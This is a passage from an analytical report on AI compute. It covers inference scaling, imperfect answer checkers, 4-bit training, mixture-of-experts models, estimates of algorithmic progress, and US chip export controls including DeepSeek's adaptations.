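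At first, scaling up reinforcement learning improved models with little extra compute because it started from such a low level. Raising it from 1% to 10% of the initial training compute increases the total by only about 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as initial training, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart that the AI company xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that its model Grok 4 had already reached the point where the two were equal.

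Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer answers useful, but disputes both of Ord's pessimistic conclusions. His factor of 10,000 comes from slopes estimated from a few points on charts whose horizontal axes have no numbers. Better methods can also change the slope, and in one study at a smaller scale, an improved form of reinforcement learning had more than twice the slope of a standard one.

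Epoch AI's main reply is that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to solve the same share. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. If a difficult job costs $50,000 each time when an AI system can first do it, it would cost $2,000 two years later at the fivefold rate and $500 at the tenfold rate.

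The decline may slow. Some of it comes from distillation, in which developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones. Epoch AI acknowledges that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and may look better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. Very small models may also be unable to do some kinds of work, however well developers train them.

The cost of old tasks can fall while the cost of new ones rises, and much of the dispute is about the newest tasks. The research organisation METR measures progress by the length of task that an AI agent succeeds at half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would take. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks whether agents manage longer tasks only because their users spend more. But longer tasks naturally take more computation. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more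 compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, counts a gain as inference scaling only if the AI's cost rises relative to what a person would charge for the same task. If a one-hour task costs $5 with an agent and $100 with a person, and a ten-hour task costs $50 and $1,000, the agent costs 5% as much as the person in both cases, so its relative cost has not risen.

By this measure, Redwood Research finds that successive leading models have not become more expensive. Even with spending on each task capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that agents can complete still doubles about every three months. This is strong evidence against Ord's view of agents, because the cap should have slowed the trend if rising spending were behind it. The evidence covers only the kinds of tasks METR uses, and the steady cost relative to people depends on continued improvements in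 models and chips. A developer who could no longer train better models would lose some of those improvements.

### Imperfect checkers and hard questions

In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues tested how much repeated sampling improves a model's results. One task was to fix a set of real software faults, with existing tests to check each repair. An open model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, at least one repair passed the tests for 56% of the faults.

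Extra attempts helped much less when there was no automatic way to check the answers. In one experiment, a small Llama model tried MATH problems up to 10,000 times. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when a vote or a scoring model picked the answer, the largest improvement in the share answered correctly over that range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

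A short calculation shows why. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and wrongly accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones. However many attempts the model makes, the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + f·(1 − p))

Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the model is right in 10% of attempts, 92% of accepted answers are right. On harder questions, where the model is right in only 1% of attempts, the figure falls to about 50%, so the same checker is much less useful. Once the checker has accepted an answer, making more attempts doesn't raise the share of accepted answers that are right.

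More search can even make answers worse. In Snell and colleagues' experiment, intensive search found solutions that the scoring model rated more highly than they deserved, such as ones padded with repetitive steps or only one or two steps long. On easy problems, accuracy fell as the search grew. The most elaborate search method was generally the least accurate for a given amount of compute.

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) reproduces this pattern in a simple statistical model. When a perfect judge chooses the best of k attempts, the error falls in proportion to 1/k², but with a poor judge it falls at first and then rises beyond some best number of attempts. Halder and Pehlevan saw the same turning point when one small language model judged another's answers to school mathematics problems, while with a much better judge the error kept falling. In their statistical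 model, the advantage of extra attempts over extra training data shrinks as the task gets harder.

Extra reasoning is also a poor replacement for knowledge. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% correctly and o3-mini 15%, although o3-mini is better at mathematics. A model that never learned the date of an obscure event can't work it out by reasoning. It can look the date up with a search engine, but then the knowledge comes from the web, not from the extra computation.

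### The same chips do both jobs

Inference needs chips too, so replacing training with inference can make a general chip shortage worse. Suppose a company uses one unit of compute for training and one for answering its users. If it cuts training to 0.1 units and makes up for this by raising inference to 10 units, its total compute rises from 2 units to 10.1.

At this exchange rate, the switch saves chips only if training originally took more than ten times as much compute as inference. If cutting training compute to a tenth requires 100 times as much inference compute, training must originally have taken more than 110 times as much as inference. Large AI companies are far below both thresholds. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite reports that inference took 60% of Google's machine-learning energy between 2019 and 2021, and 65% of the energy for a language model at Meta in 2022.

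The split between training and inference that minimizes total compute depends on how much extra inference is needed to make up for a cut in training. If a tenfold cut in training requires ten times the inference, a company needs the least total compute when it uses equal amounts for both. If the same cut requires 100 times the inference, the company should use half as much compute for inference as for training. A company already close to the best split would save little by shifting more compute from training to inference, even if chips became scarcer.

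Inference compute is a more useful substitute for training compute when something other than the total number of chips limits training. A large training run needs many thousands of closely connected chips, usually in one place, for months. A company can run a trained model on separate groups of chips in different cities, including its oldest chips. Longer reasoning also needs no new training text, so it can help a developer who has chips but has run out of good data.

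Using inference compute in place of training compute works best for a small number of valuable questions. A developer can spend thousands of dollars on each of a few research problems without offering the same service to millions of users. It can also train a new model on the best answers, as Snell and colleagues suggest, so that later users get some of the benefit without paying for the long reasoning each time. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes this use of inference in training from inference for customers, because its cost doesn't recur with every use. Training on the best answers still requires a reliable way to identify them.

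## Lower precision, sparsity and mixture-of-experts

A developer that can't get more chips or power can try to use what it has more efficiently. It can store numbers in fewer bits, so that each operation takes less silicon and energy, or design a model that needs fewer operations per token.

### Fewer bits per number

Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store or process each number. For years most developers trained large models at 16 bits. An 8-bit number takes half the memory and half the time to move to the processor. The circuit that multiplies numbers shrinks by more than half, because halving the number of digits cuts the work to roughly a quarter, as in long multiplication by hand.

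In 2014 Mark Horowitz of Stanford University estimated that, on the chips of the time, a 32-bit multiplication took 3.7 picojoules of energy and a 16-bit multiplication took 1.1 picojoules. Fetching a 32-bit number from main memory took about 640 picojoules. Moving numbers therefore used far more energy than multiplying them, unless the chip reused each number many times.

Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 4-bit number format. Four bits allow only sixteen patterns, which in this format stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Most numbers inside a model are much smaller than the nonzero values, so the chip stores a scale factor with every block of 16 numbers, chosen so that the largest number in the block becomes 6.

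Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.03. The scale factor is then 0.005, and another number in the block, 0.011, becomes 2.2. The chip rounds this to 2 and later reads it as 0.010, an error of 9%. If a whole table shared one scale factor and contained a single value of 3, the scale factor would be 0.5 and every number in this block would round to zero. Small blocks therefore reduce rounding errors. Storing the scale factors raises the real size to about 4.5 bits per number.

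Training adjusts parameters in millions of small steps, so even tiny errors add up if they all go the same way. To prevent this, Nvidia rounds some numbers up or down at random. A 2.2 becomes 2 four times out of five and 3 once out of five, so the average is still 2.2. Nvidia also blends neighbouring numbers before some calculations, so that one very large value causes less error, and keeps about 15% of the layers at higher precision.

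### How low training can go

The first systematic study was discouraging about 4 bits. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 language models at 3 to 16 bits, none with more than 1.7 billion parameters, and found that low precision has the same effect as making the model smaller:

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

N is the number of parameters, P is the number of bits and γ is a constant. The formula includes a cube because rounding separately damages the model's parameters, its intermediate results and what it stores about earlier tokens.

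If the compute needed for training is proportional to the number of bits, the best precision is the one with the most effective parameters per bit. Kumar and colleagues estimate that this is 7 to 8 bits for any compute budget. We calculated the table from their formula, with γ set so that the optimum falls at 7.5 bits. The last two columns give the gain as a multiple of the training compute available at 16 bits.

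| Bits | Effective share of parameters | Gain if rounding did no harm | Gain after allowing for the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 66% | 2 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 26% | 4 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 6% | 8 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1% | 16 | 0.2 |

At 4 bits, the larger model needed to make up for rounding uses up nearly the whole saving. Below 4 bits, the developer would do better to stay at 16 bits.

These figures depend on how well the software rounds, and Kumar and colleagues used fairly simple rounding. *QuEST* (2025) presents a method that trains stably even with 1-bit numbers and finds the best trade-off at around 4 bits instead of 7 or 8. In the opening section's terms, this is an invention that reduces the need for compute, rather than a move to another known mix of inputs.

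Better rounding has not removed the diminishing returns. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) still models each successive bit removed as doing more harm than the last. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) finds that a model trained at low precision eventually gets worse with more training text. Larger models, more bits and smaller blocks all delay this.

### What the large 4-bit runs lost

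Since 2025 Nvidia has trained models in its 4-bit format at a scale that makes the small experiments less important. The first had 12 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Its loss stayed within 1% of that of a matching 8-bit model for most of the run, and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher.

The largest is Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. Nobody trained a 16-bit model of that size for comparison. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that Nvidia instead copied the partly trained model at three points and continued training each copy at 16 bits for 74 billion tokens. The average difference in loss from the original run was below 0.4%. This could understate the harm from lower precision, because a model trained at 16 bits from the start might have had a larger advantage.

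*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared several 4-bit methods on two smaller models. The best combination came within 1.2% of 16-bit training on one model and within 0.81% on the other.

A 1% gap in loss is significant because only about 8% of the total loss is avoidable at Chinchilla's size, according to the corrected scaling law. The next table uses that law to convert each gap into the extra training compute needed to close it. The conversion is rough, since these models were trained on different text and have different designs.

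| 4-bit model | Training tokens | Compared with | Gap in loss | Extra compute to close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters | 10 trillion | 8 bits | just over 1.5% | 2.7 times |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | 16 bits | under 1.2% | up to 2.2 times |
| 30 billion, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | 16 bits | under 0.81% | up to 1.7 times |
| 550 billion, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | 16 bits, continued from the same model | under 0.4% | up to 1.3 times |

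By this measure, the 12-billion-parameter model gained little or nothing from 4 bits, because Blackwell chips do 4-bit arithmetic only two to three times as fast as 8-bit. But it nearly matched its 8-bit twin on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning (62.58% against 62.62%), although it scored about three points lower on programming. Nvidia also found that finishing the run at 16 bits removes much of the gap between the two models.

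Test scores are too noisy to settle the question. When Agrusa and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model three times with the same method, its MMLU-Pro score varied by nearly 10% of its value. I would therefore give more weight to the loss, but the conversion above probably makes 4-bit training look worse than it is.

Some layers still need more bits. The 8-billion-parameter model broke down after about 300 billion tokens when every layer used 4 bits, even with the best method. Short experiments would not have shown this, and the ranking of the methods kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens. Agrusa and colleagues, most of whom work at Nvidia, say that 4-bit training still has no definitive solution.

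### Speed in practice, and four halvings

At their peak, Nvidia's latest chips do 4-bit arithmetic four to six times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. Whole training runs speed up less, and *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* deals with the accuracy of 4-bit training rather than its running time. If matrix multiplication takes 80% of the time and becomes four times as fast, and nothing else speeds up, the run takes 40% as long as before, a 2.5-fold gain. In 2023 Houwen Peng and colleagues at Microsoft measured the gain from 8-bit training, and a model with 175 billion parameters trained 75% faster than at 16 bits. Doubling the speed of all the work would have made training 100% faster.

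Lower precision also saves less memory in training than the number of bits suggests. Nvidia keeps the main copy of each parameter, its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) and the records of past adjustments at 32 bits. With the usual method, these take 16 bytes per parameter, or 192 gigabytes for the 12-billion-parameter model, while the 4-bit copy used for the arithmetic takes about 7 gigabytes. A finished model needs only the 4-bit copy, so low precision saves a larger share of memory in inference.

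Developers can also train at 16 bits and then round the finished model to fewer bits. This does more harm to models trained on a lot of text for their size. Kumar and colleagues found that the damage grows roughly as a power of the ratio of training tokens to parameters. Eventually, training on more text makes the rounded model worse. A developer who trains a small model on a lot of text to save inference compute will therefore save less by rounding it.

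Precision can be halved only four times between 16 bits and 1 bit. If each halving doubled the speed without harming the model, the total gain would be 16-fold, or about two years of growth in training compute at the recent pace. The 4-bit runs have already used two of these halvings. The other two could add at most another fourfold gain, and nobody has trained a leading model at 2 bits or 1 bit.

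### How a mixture of experts works

An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many blocks of parameters called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token, sends it to the highest-scoring ones, and adds up their results. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 512 experts per layer and uses 22 of them for each token, along with some parts that every token passes through. Of its 550 billion parameters, 55 billion are active, meaning they are used for a given token.

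The experts sit on different chips, so the router has to spread the work evenly. If eight chips each hold an eighth of the experts but one receives a quarter of the tokens, the other seven have to wait for it, and the step takes twice as long as it should. Experts that receive few tokens also learn little. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training loss, but a strong penalty sends some tokens to experts that don't suit them. DeepSeek instead slightly lowers the router's scores for overloaded experts until the load evens out.

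In 2021 William Fedus, Barret Zoph and Noam Shazeer at Google reported that one of their mixture-of-experts models matched the quality of a dense model in as little as a seventh of the training time on the same hardware.

### Total and active parameters

*Parameters vs FLOPs* fitted an early scaling law for such models, and *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) uses the same form, following *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025):

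L = e + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + j/[(1 − S)^δ·N^γ]

N is the total number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and S is the sparsity, roughly the share of the model that each token skips. The first three terms make up the ordinary scaling law. The last two describe the effect of sparsity, and the final term allows that effect to depend on the model's size.

Skipping parameters also saves arithmetic, which the developer can use for a larger model or more text. In the 2026 fits, this more than made up for the harm at all five compute budgets, and sparser models had a lower loss, with more parameters in total and fewer active ones. But the budgets included only arithmetic, and a developer also pays for memory and for the network between chips, so the best design for a real cluster may be less sparse.

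*Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) examines how to design these models when memory is limited. Across its models, total parameters alone explained 93% of the variation in performance, and active parameters alone explained 64%. Together they explained 99%, though their effects are hard to separate because the two tend to rise together. The paper recommends using as many total parameters as memory permits and dividing them among few experts, with a large share of those experts active.

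Extreme sparsity may not help even if memory is plentiful. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) finds that about seven active experts work best and that models can be too sparse as well as too dense, but it tested models only up to 9 billion parameters. Nvidia's choice of 22 active experts doesn't directly contradict this, since expert size varies between designs.

Data needs may grow more slowly than the total number of parameters. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives an error bound in which the data needed depends on the active parameters, plus a routing term that grows with the logarithm of the number of experts. Doubling the number of experts from 512 to 1,024 while keeping 22 active would raise that term by only about 17%. However, the bound includes no benefit from extra experts, which conflicts with the experiments,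 so I would not rely on it for much more than the direction of the effect.

### Mistral Large 4

The French company Mistral released a preview of its Large 4 model in October 2026. *Large 4*, by Gerke, reported that the preview had about 49 billion active parameters. Mistral (2026) gives 52 billion for the finished version, out of a total of 1.05 trillion. The model therefore needs about a twentieth of the arithmetic per token that a dense model of the same total size would.

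Mistral Large 4 needs as much memory as a dense model with the same total number of parameters. At 8 bits, its 1.05 trillion parameters fill 1.05 terabytes, which takes eight H200 chips or fourteen H100s, not counting the memory for users' conversations. A dense model of 52 billion parameters would need the same amount of arithmetic but fit on one H100. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the 4-bit version takes about 610 gigabytes and runs on four of Nvidia's B200 chips. Others have compressed the model to 233 gigabytes, nominally at 1 bit per parameter but nearer 1.8 on average, and nobody has published how much quality that loses.

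The twentyfold saving is overstated, because a dense model with all 1.05 trillion parameters would also be more capable than Large 4. Developers use a rule of thumb that a mixture-of-experts model performs like a dense one whose size is the geometric mean of the total and active parameters, which is about 234 billion for Large 4. Compared with a dense model of that size, Large 4 needs 4.5 times less arithmetic but 4.5 times more memory.

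If the rule held everywhere, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between memory and arithmetic would be 1, and a developer could keep replacing arithmetic with memory indefinitely. Nobody has shown that the rule holds for models this large, and it can't hold at the extreme, where each token would use almost none of the model's parameters.

Memory must be fast as well as large. If 64 tokens arrive at once and each picks 22 of 512 experts at random, the chips must read 94% of the experts from memory, yet each expert processes fewer than three tokens on average. Giving each expert 100 tokens would require about 2,300 tokens at a time. This favours large services over someone running the model at home.

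*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which describes a smaller model in the same family, reports that the main bottleneck is reading experts from memory when users want quick replies, and traffic between chips when a company serves as many users as possible. Nvidia's engineers compress each token's data to a quarter of its size before sending it to the experts, which reduces memory and network traffic. They use the savings to include four times as many experts and activate four times as many for each token.

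### Facts and reasoning

Inactive parameters improve a model's memory more than its reasoning. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) tested this with two artificial tasks. In the first, models had to memorise a phone book and recall the numbers. Adding experts steadily improved recall even though each token still passed through only two of them, so the total parameter count predicted the score.

In the second task, models had to find the shortest path between two points in 50-point networks they had not seen before. Adding experts did not consistently help, and the number of active parameters was a better predictor of performance. The paper's explanation is that a path-finding step needs many numbers to interact at once, and inactive experts can't contribute to that.

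Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li also measured how much language models memorize in 2024, using made-up biographies. Dense models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Models with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less per parameter, although they used less than 9% of their parameters for each token.

Small artificial tasks may exaggerate sparse models' weakness in reasoning. A model that writes out its steps can solve problems it couldn't solve in a single token, and a sparse model needs little arithmetic per token. The longer reasoning described in the previous section may therefore partly make up for having fewer active parameters.

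### Sparse attention and pruning

Attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones, takes more work as a text gets longer. Sparse attention reduces this work by relating each token to only some of the earlier ones. DeepSeek's version selects 2,048, so at the end of a 131,072-token text, the model runs the full attention calculation on one sixty-fourth of the tokens. It still has to run a simpler calculation on all of them to make the selection.

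Nvidia instead replaces most attention layers with layers that keep a fixed-size summary. In the 30-billion-parameter model that Agrusa and colleagues used, only 6 of the 52 layers have attention. On long answers, Nemotron 3 Ultra produced 1.6 times as many tokens per second as Qwen 3.5, even though Ultra has 55 billion active parameters and Qwen has only 17 billion. Fewer operations per token evidently don't guarantee more speed, but the comparison is less reliable because Nvidia ran its own model on different software from the other models.

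In 2023 Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh pruned half the parameters from a 175-billion-parameter model, setting them to zero, with little loss of accuracy. But scattered zeros rarely save time, because chips process numbers in regular blocks. Nvidia's chips can skip the zeros and run up to twice as fast if two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero, though this pattern reduces accuracy more than choosing freely which parameters to remove.

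The same problem limits low precision. Mistral recommends its 4-bit version of an earlier model, Large 3, for B200 chips, which have circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. The older A100 and H100 can run it, but they must first convert the numbers back to a longer format, so on those chips the 4-bit version saves memory but not arithmetic.

### Do the gains multiply?

The methods make demands on different inputs, and low precision supplies some of the memory that a mixture of experts uses up.

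| Method | Saves | Needs more of |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | arithmetic, memory, energy | new chips, and larger models or longer training for the same loss |
| Mixture-of-experts | arithmetic and energy per token | memory, and capacity to move data |
| Sparse attention | work on long texts | research, and a step to select tokens |
| Pruning | inference compute and memory | training compute, since the full model comes first |

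Nemotron 3 Ultra's experts and 4-bit arithmetic together give a saving of roughly sixfold, compared with a nominal 40-fold (tenfold from the experts and fourfold from the arithmetic). By the rule of thumb, a dense model as good as Ultra would have about 174 billion parameters, which reduces the saving from the experts to 3.2-fold. If 4-bit arithmetic makes training 2.5 times as fast but offsetting the higher loss takes 1.3 times the compute, the saving from the arithmetic falls to 1.9-fold. The combined saving is still equivalent to more than a year of growth in training compute at the recent pace, but the estimate depends on several rough assumptions.

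These methods interfere with each other most when a model has to remember facts. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding finished models to 8 bits left their stored knowledge intact, while rounding to 4 bits cut it from 2 bits of knowledge per parameter to 0.7. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* likewise suggests that low precision does more harm the more data a model is trained on relative to its size. A developer who adds experts to store more facts and then rounds them to 4 bits may lose some of the added capacity.

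Training in 4 bits may also waste some of the experts' parameters. By the end of Nemotron 3 Super's training, 7% of its parameters were receiving no adjustment, mostly in channels of the experts that had faded towards zero. In a test on a smaller model, 4-bit training left about three times as many parameters unadjusted as 16-bit training did. The number returned to normal when Nvidia's engineers switched back to 16 bits, so the damage seems to be at least partly reversible.

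## Better algorithms in place of compute, and the test of chip export controls

Low precision and mixtures of experts are two of many changes that let a developer train an equally good model with less compute. Researchers measure the combined effect of these changes with one number, algorithmic efficiency. If it triples in a year, a developer can match last year's best model with a third of the training compute. Estimates of the yearly gain differ enormously, partly because the data are poor and partly because the estimates count different things.

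### Four ways of counting

The simplest method is to fix a level of performance and record the least training compute that anyone has needed to reach it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this for AlexNet, the leading program for recognising images in 2012. By 2019 developers could match it with 44 times less compute, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) finds that the estimated pace can vary about tenfold between an easy target and a hard one. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little extra compute, so new methods appear to save less.

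Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used a statistical model instead. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted the usual scaling law with one addition, that each parameter and each token of data becomes more useful every year:

effective parameters = N·e^(g·t), effective data = D·e^(h·t)

Here t is the number of years since a base year, and g and h are the rates of improvement. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so algorithms raise effective compute at the rate g + h. The compute needed for a given loss is estimated to halve every 8.4 months, or fall nearly threefold a year. This estimate covers pretraining, the initial training on text, but not reinforcement learning or anything else that happens afterwards.

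Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, cover the whole process by measuring what finished models can do. They use METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent succeeds at half the time. They compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which differ in compute but hardly in algorithms, and found that 1% more training compute lengthened the horizon by about 0.45%.

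This slope can be used to estimate how much algorithms improved. Horizons grew about 3.3-fold a year, which at that slope would take about 13.7 times as much effective compute. Training compute grew about fourfold, so algorithms must have supplied the remaining factor of about 3.4. The published result is 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 2-fold to 37-fold. The interval is wide because a small error in the slope has a large effect on the result. At a slope of 0.6 instead of 0.45, the same calculation gives only 1.8-fold.

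Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, has since given a higher estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), he guesses that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, counting all training compute, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. One of the studies he considers, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), compared individual models of similar ability and found savings of 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. The paper calls this method quite unreliable, and it can produce implausible figures when the models were released close together. GPT-5, for example, came out a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute, which extrapolates to a 244-million-fold saving (5^12) over a year.

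The highest estimates are for catching up, or matching a capability that some model already has. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) groups models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on a combined index of tests and tracks the least compute needed to reach each score. That compute falls 16-fold a year by the median estimate and about 60-fold by a weighted average.

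Catching up is easier than leading, because a follower can train on a stronger model's output and already knows that the goal is achievable. The figures may still be too high. A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* points out that developers increasingly tune models to the tests, and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to inference. Even so, the critic and the post's author both forecast a saving of somewhat more than tenfold for the following year.

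### Savings that grow with scale

All these estimates assume that algorithms improve over time, independently of growth in compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training models with old and new designs.

They began with a small, modern Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They replaced its components one at a time with older versions and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The savings overlapped, so multiplying them together predicted a 21.7-fold saving over an LSTM, the main design the Transformer replaced, while the measured saving was 7.9-fold.

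Next they trained three kinds of model at several sizes, from 1.6 million to about 30 million parameters: LSTMs, modern Transformers, and "retro" Transformers without the main improvements made since 2017. The modern Transformer beat the retro one by about the same factor at every size, but its advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss to 29-fold at a lower one.

An advantage grows like this when the two designs have different exponents in their scaling laws. If the avoidable loss falls as C^(−b), where C is training compute, then

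saving ∝ C^(1 − b_old/b_new)

where C is the compute that the old design uses. Suppose, purely for illustration, that b is 0.08 for the old design and 0.10 for the new one. The saving then rises as C^0.2, so it becomes 2.5 times larger whenever compute grows a hundredfold.

The other change that matters more at large scale is the correction of an early scaling law. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to use extra compute mostly for larger models and much less for more data. Hoffmann's team showed in 2022 that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The two recommendations hardly differ for small models but diverge as models get larger.

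Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to typical training runs of 2023, which used about 10^22 operations. They attribute a 352-fold saving to the move from LSTMs to Transformers, 3.7-fold to the corrected scaling law and 2.6-fold to everything else they counted, including mixtures of experts. Together these multiply to a saving of about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two depend on scale and account for 88% of the total, measured in logarithms so that the shares add up. For a model trained with 10^16 operations, the total saving might be only 20-fold. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the work as finding progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale.

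Scale-dependent algorithms, such as the Transformer, gain a larger advantage over older designs as compute grows. A developer whose compute stops growing therefore stops getting further gains from them, and needs new inventions to make more progress. If better algorithms instead multiplied compute by the same factor at every scale, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between algorithms and compute would be 1, and a developer with half the chips could compensate with algorithms twice as good.

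These experiments show that compute makes certain algorithms more valuable, but they don't measure σ. However, if the savings available at a fixed amount of compute eventually run out, algorithms and compute are complements, and the total saving limits output. So far, the improvements since 2017 that work at every scale have together reduced compute needs by a fairly small factor.

The choice of baseline can also make algorithms appear to improve when they haven't. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models with no new algorithmic ideas. The models' efficiency seems to rise by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but doesn't rise at all when compared with ordinary Transformers.

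### How well the challenge holds up

The study's main weakness is its extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, but the conclusions are about runs roughly a million times larger. A small error in the exponents would change the result greatly, and LSTMs might have scaled better with more tuning. Even if the extrapolation is right, the study leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained relative to the estimate by Ho and colleagues.

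The argument would be stronger without another of the study's assumptions, that mixtures of experts give a twofold saving at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers that found savings of 7-fold and 20-fold, both growing with compute. Using an earlier version of the study's figures, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025 with compute growing as it did, but would have doubled every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10^18 operations. Most of the progress at that fixed scale comes from the change from LSTMs to Transformers.

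Better data may explain much of what is missing. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on every combination of seven public recipes and seven public datasets, one of each per year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, better datasets reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Changing both together reduced it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in all, much less than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains. Careful selection of data may also help large models less, because they have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

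Some of the 700-fold saving on GPT-2 mentioned in the opening section may come from hardware and data, so it may not contradict the finding that algorithms have improved slowly for small Transformers like GPT-2. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines a similar case, a program called nanochat that matches GPT-2 for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. Its author guesses that the 600-fold fall in cost consists of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 8-fold from better data and 12.5-fold from better algorithms and software. On these guesses, data, algorithms and software together improved 1.9-fold a year, and algorithms and software alone improved 1.4-fold. This fits the finding of slow progress at small scale, but the guesses are too rough to confirm it.

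Models improved considerably in 2025 without much growth in training compute, as Epoch AI points out, and this is the hardest fact to reconcile with the challenge. Reinforcement learning and better data are plausible reasons for the improvement, and the experiments covered neither. So progress for developers with limited compute probably depends more on data and post-training than on finding a new architecture as important as the Transformer.

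The next table converts the estimates into the time needed to make up for having a tenth of the compute. The last column is this report's own calculation and assumes the developer only has to reach a fixed level of capability.

| Source | What it counts | Saving per year | Time to make up a tenfold shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | public recipes and datasets, small models | 1.57-fold | 5.1 years |
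| Cunningham and colleagues, on Gundlach's study | pretraining, small scale | 1.5-fold | 5.7 years |
| the same | pretraining, frontier scale | 2.5-fold | 2.5 years |
| Ho and colleagues | pretraining | about 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| Whitfill and colleagues | all training | 3.5-fold | 1.8 years |
| Epoch AI | all training, best guess | 10-fold | 1 year |
| MIRI | catching up | 16- to 60-fold | 7 to 10 months |

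### The chip controls

United States export controls on China are the nearest thing to an experiment on whether better algorithms can replace compute. Since 2022 they have limited the chips that some very capable Chinese developers can buy, while American developers have faced no such limit.

| Date | Change in the rules | Effect on buyers in China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence required for chips that are fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data | No A100 or H100, but Nvidia offers the A800 and H800, which exchange data more slowly |
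| October 2023 | Slow connections no longer exempt a chip | No A800 or H800, but Nvidia offers the H20, with about 15% of the H100's speed at arithmetic |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Sales stop until the United States relents in July |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Approved customers can apply to buy a much faster chip |

The first rule left a large gap. For about a year, Chinese companies could legally buy the H800, which did the low-precision arithmetic used in AI as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips at less than half the speed.

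### What DeepSeek did with weaker chips

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, after training it on 2,048 H800s. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Spreading experts across many chips creates heavy traffic between the chips, which the H800 handles badly. DeepSeek's engineers therefore sent each token to experts on at most four servers. They also reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data, and scheduled the work so that data moved while other units did arithmetic.

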